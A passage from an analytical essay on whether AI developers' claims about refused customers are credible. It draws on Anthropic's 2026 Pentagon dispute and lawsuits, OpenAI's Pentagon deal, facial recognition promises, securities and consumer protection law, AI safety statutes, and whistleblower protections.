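These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They also sound very different from Amodei's statement four days before the lawsuit, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. Both accounts could be true, because the formal designation applied to work on Pentagon contracts, while Rao's figure allowed for customers who might interpret the ban more broadly. But each side had a reason to emphasise different facts, since Amodei was trying to reassure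 customers and the executives were trying to persuade a judge that the harm was serious.

The government's retaliation, not the refusal, would also have caused most of the billions in losses. If the Pentagon had found another supplier without retaliating, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth up to $200 million and any military business that might have followed. Still, Hegseth had described the punishment two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew it was risking much more. This makes the refusal a more convincing costly signal than an estimate of lost revenue that a company publishes afterwards.

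The actual loss is still unclear. From late March, a court order limited the immediate damage, but in October Anthropic was still warning investors that the government's actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law meant to prevent sabotage. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

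On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the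 full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

### Why the Pentagon's word is strong evidence

The two courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully, but they agreed on what Anthropic had refused. The Washington court's April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called the refusal to allow the two uses the "impetus" for the designation. Lin thought the real motive was Anthropic's criticism, but she described the refusal in the same way.

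The Pentagon would have had good reason to expose a false claim. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the terms, or if nobody had asked it to change them, Hegseth could have embarrassed the company by saying so. Instead, he denounced it for refusing. The emails add to this evidence because Amodei explained his objections in them before the dispute became public. A lax developer would be very unlikely to produce the same evidence, since it would have to provoke one of its most powerful customers and endure the consequences.

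Some details remain disputed. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for permission each time it wanted an exception to the two limits, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. The two sides kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here", so Anthropic may have been about to accept a compromise that outsiders have never seen.

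The evidence also doesn't show that the Pentagon obeyed the limits while using Claude, although Anthropic can prove that it never agreed to the two uses. The limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see the Pentagon's prompts.

The Pentagon's confirmation is also not evidence about Anthropic's other customers. The Pentagon doesn't know what agreements Anthropic has with foreign police forces or private surveillance companies, and has no reason to investigate.

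Most refused customers will also keep quiet. The Pentagon had a grievance and a large audience, but a small spyware firm would only draw attention to itself by complaining that an AI developer had turned it away. Leaks sometimes reveal customers that a company accepted, as with Hacking Team's invoices and the Guardian's reporting on Microsoft, but outsiders can't rely on them.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

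OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It said the agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety checks, and with security-cleared employees involved. After criticism, it announced additional wording about the surveillance of Americans.

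As written, these limits resemble the ones the Pentagon had just rejected. But Hegseth wrote on the day of the announcement that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and that its position would never waver. Either he gave OpenAI something he had refused Anthropic, or OpenAI's limits prohibit little that the law allows. The second fits better with the contract's reliance on "all lawful use" and with the loopholes readers of Astral Codex Ten found in the relevant law.

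OpenAI may have a practical advantage if its safety checks work as described, because it could notice or block some forbidden uses, while Anthropic had only its customer's promise. Amodei dismissed these checks as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion deserves some caution too.

Outsiders can read OpenAI's announcements and the parts of the contract it chose to publish. They can't read the whole contract or see what the safety checks have blocked, and much of the work is secret. The Pentagon's statements are also much weaker evidence here than they were in its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon both want the public to believe that their agreement is responsible, so neither has a reason to contradict the other. Anthropic's refusal is easier to believe partly because its negotiations with the Pentagon failed.

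### Contracts that governments publish

Many governments publish notices of the contracts they sign, and some list the AI systems their agencies use. These records come from the customer, so the developer can't leave out an embarrassing sale. They often omit secret work, though, and a buyer that gets an AI model through another supplier may name only that supplier. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

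Journalists have used such records to check two promises about facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software and that it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition service, Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely.

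In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system. The contract notice showed that the system would begin with fingerprints and later match faces for immigration officials and the police. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose facial recognition. It said the system would compare photographs of suspects with a database and could not process video, which it would need to pick out faces in a crowd.

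IBM's explanation is consistent with the exact words of its promise. But in September 2020 IBM told the US Commerce Department that the riskiest kind of facial recognition was "one-to-many" matching, which compares one face with many stored images, as the Home Office system does. IBM may have had good reasons to think this project was safe, but few people who read the headlines in 2020 would have expected the company to build a face-matching system for the police.

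The evidence against Amazon is weaker. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop noticed that the US Justice Department's list of AI systems included an FBI project using Rekognition. The department described it as a way to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video. Amazon said that its ban covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition had many other features. It denied relaxing the ban.

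Amazon could be right, since software can find a gun in a photograph without identifying anybody. The government's list didn't show whether the FBI had access to face comparison, or whether Amazon considered the FBI a police department. To settle this, an outsider would need to know which features the FBI's account could use, and that information was in Amazon's and the FBI's records.

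## Does legal liability make these claims more credible?

When journalists questioned IBM and Amazon about facial recognition, both companies pointed to the exact wording of their promises, but neither had to persuade a judge. If a court or regulator can punish a false claim about refused customers, a dishonest developer takes a risk by making one. That risk depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that someone discovers the lie.

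### When a penalty deters a lie

A company that cares only about money will lie if it gains more than it expects to pay. A penalty deters the lie when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer could win $50 million of extra business by falsely claiming to have no surveillance customers. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the lie. Few courts would impose a fine that large for one sentence in a press release, so whether liability deters false claims depends on something else raising the chance of detection, such as an audit, a leak or a customer who discloses the contract.

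Penalties for individuals can deter false claims at lower odds of getting caught than penalties for the company can. A general counsel gains much less from a false claim than the company does, and can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders.

### False statements to investors

US securities law forbids companies, including private ones, to deceive people who buy or sell their shares. An investor who sues for fraud generally has to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The statement must also be material, which under the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

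Revenue lost through refusals can quickly become immaterial at a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Losing $300 million a year would have meant losing more than 5% of annual sales at the earlier rate, but less than 0.5% at the later one. A small sum can still be material if it conceals something investors care about, such as a forbidden customer.

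Vague claims usually escape liability because nobody can prove them false. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. Shareholders sued, but in 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the code was aspirational and made no factual claim that could be false. A court would probably rule the same way on an AI developer's statement that "We take great care over whom we supply", whereas "We refused 31 of 46 requests for domestic surveillance in 2026" is specific enough to be false.

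Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" falls between these. It gives an amount but no time period or method of calculation, so an investor would struggle to prove it false.

The law is also lenient about omissions. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. A developer is therefore fairly safe if it says nothing about its surveillance customers, but it takes more of a risk if it describes its refusals in detail and leaves out a large deal it accepted.

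### The AI-washing cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, has punished several companies for exaggerating what they do with AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia ($225,000) and Global Predictions ($175,000). Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia had claimed for years that it fed its clients' data into AI to choose investments, but it had never built such a system. SEC staff learned this in 2021 when they examined the firm, which they could do because Delphia was a registered adviser. No examiner has a similar right to inspect an AI developer's customer list.

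The SEC's later cases involved larger sums:

- In June 2024 it charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. It alleged that Raz had invented customers and forged contracts to hide the lie.
- In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed. It imposed no fine.
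- In April 2025 it charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that human contractors were making purchases that Saniger said the software made.

All of these claims were specific enough to disprove. Joonko's invented customers are the closest to fabricated refusals, but an invented refusal is easier to hide. An investor who doubts that a customer exists can ask for evidence of its payments, whereas a refused customer would never have made any.

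### What Anthropic told its investors

The rules are stricter for a prospectus, the document in which a company offers its shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses caused by a material falsehood in a prospectus without proving that the company knew it was false. The section also covers required facts that the company left out.

Anthropic (2026) and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, an offering worth about $81 billion. If the exposure of a false statement pushed the price just over $1 below $83, investors would lose about $1 billion, the penalty required in the example above. But investors have no claim under Section 11 while the shares stay above $83, and Anthropic would not have to pay for any part of a fall that it could show had another cause. The SEC also does not vouch for prospectuses,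 and Anthropic stated on the cover of its own that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Rijo puts revenue for that period at about $33.2 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. That appears to be more than the "several hundred million dollars" Anthropic gave up by excluding firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

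The comparison is rough because Amodei didn't give a period. Many of the violators may also have been dangerous only to Anthropic's business. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, which means querying a model many times to train another one. The figure also doesn't identify any customer. Even so, none of the developers' transparency reports includes anything as close to a total for omitted acceptances. Securities law probably explains why Anthropic published the figure, since revenue that would disappear under perfect enforcement matters to anyone valuing the company.

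Anthropic was less confident about its controls in the prospectus than in its public statements. Zhou reports that the company admitted its measures for complying with export controls had not always been effective. It had voluntarily disclosed noncompliance, and third parties had circumvented its controls. Export controls are separate from Anthropic's own rule on Chinese ownership, but both require the company to know who its customers are. Zhou's list of the main disclosures about China doesn't include an estimate of the revenue lost through the ownership rule.

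The wording on the Pentagon dispute was also cautious. Anthropic's executives had given a court sworn estimates in the hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, but in the prospectus the company wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Saying that a harm "may" happen is legally risky if it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for describing the misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that a developer had already misused some.

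*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This makes sense for a company selling shares, since many investors would rather it had made the sales it turned down. A precise figure for forgone revenue would therefore be more believable in a prospectus than in a press release, because the company would be liable for it and because it might put off investors.

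But securities law protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote much about what shareholders might lose but little about the risks to everyone else. If a customer used Claude to spy on someone, that person couldn't sue under Section 11 unless they owned shares.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. It had filed a confidential draft by June, according to PitchBook (2026), and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that its listing was expected in 2027.

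Other companies' filings can make a lie easier to detect. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 documents in the SEC's database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic. If a listed company reported a large contract that Anthropic claimed to have refused, anyone could find the contradiction. This check doesn't cover customers that don't file with the SEC, such as a foreign police force or a small surveillance firm.

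### False statements to customers and governments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US consumer protection law. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In a settlement announced in 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its claim to offer a "robot lawyer". But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Zoom paid nothing in 2020 when it settled charges that it had falsely promised end-to-end encryption. Breaking an earlier FTC order is far more expensive. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had done so.

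California's false advertising law might cover a developer's statements about its refusals, even if the developer argues that they are a matter of public debate and unrelated to its product. Nike made that argument about letters it sent to newspapers and universities, which responded to criticism of working conditions in its Asian factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, so the law could apply. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. Californian voters narrowed the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now show that they lost money or property. A customer who chose Claude because Anthropic turns away surveillance firms might struggle to show such a loss.

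Under a US federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if no investor or consumer would care about it. An agency could therefore make a developer's claim much more credible by asking a precise question, such as "How many requests in this category did you accept last year?" An unprompted letter to Congress, such as IBM's in 2020, probably falls outside this law, which covers Congress mainly in administrative matters and formal investigations.

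A false statement can also cost a developer money it has earned from the government. Suppose an agency's contract requires the developer to certify that it doesn't supply certain foreign buyers. If the developer bills the agency knowing the certification is false, the government may be able to recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act.

### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, before releasing a new model, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. They do not have to report how many customers or uses they refused, or name the customers they accepted.

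SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer that falsely claimed to have refused a would-be bioweapons maker might therefore break this law, but one that falsely claimed to have refused a surveillance agency probably wouldn't.

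Anthropic's compliance framework lists a similar range of dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, sabotage by AI and harmful manipulation. An auditor who checked the company against that list would have little reason to ask who owns its customers.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require anything about refusals either.

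Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to document their acceptable use policy and distribution channels, and to report on serious risks to the European Commission's AI Office. The code doesn't require them to disclose refused customers or uses. But the Commission can demand information it needs to enforce the act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matched the third quarter's $17 billion, a fine based on that year's revenue could reach about $1.5 billion.

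The table uses the deterrence formula to show the largest gain that each of these penalties would deter if the company expected to pay it once.

| Penalty | Amount | Gain deterred at a 5% chance of detection | Gain deterred at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC fine on Delphia | $225,000 | $11,250 | $112,500 |
| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
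| SEC fine on Facebook | $100 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| EU maximum, based on Anthropic's estimated 2026 revenue | about $1.5 billion | $75 million | $750 million |
| FTC penalty on Facebook | $5 billion | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

A state could multiply its penalty by treating each false statement as a separate violation, and the publicity might cost the company more than the fine. Even so, the state penalties are tiny compared with the value of a large government contract.

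These laws penalize some false statements about risk but don't require figures on refusals, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish none. Greater liability could then make the remaining claims more reliable but also fewer and vaguer. American mortgage lenders can't avoid liability by staying silent, because the law requires them to report their denials and penalizes false entries.

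### What employees can reveal

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose 30 people know about a forbidden contract and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so a penalty of about $110 million would deter a lie worth $50 million. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10% and the penalty must exceed $500 million. A developer that wants to be believed could therefore require more people to approve each risky contract.

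US law protects employees who report securities fraud to the SEC and may reward them. A whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million, so a case as small as Delphia's would earn them nothing. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from contacting the SEC. The law also protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud to a manager.

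SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. A salesperson who knows which customers the company accepted would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about serious risks.

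Whistleblower protections mostly cover reports to the authorities, not to the public. Under US federal trade secrets law, an employee can give a confidential contract to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but posting it online could lead to dismissal and a lawsuit. EU law protects disclosure to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An employee who knows about a classified contract has even fewer options and would normally have to go to an inspector general or a congressional committee cleared to hear about it.

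Employees are freer to discuss matters that aren't confidential, so they can voice disagreement about the future of AI more safely than they can name a customer. Before the listing, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the dangers of AI in its prospectus, one of its research leads would be on record contradicting it.

An employee also needs a violation to report. If a developer has never made a public statement about surveillance customers, selling to one may be legal, and an employee who reveals the sale may have no protection. But if an officer has signed a dated statement that no such contract exists, the employee can report a possible fraud on investors and attach the contract as evidence.
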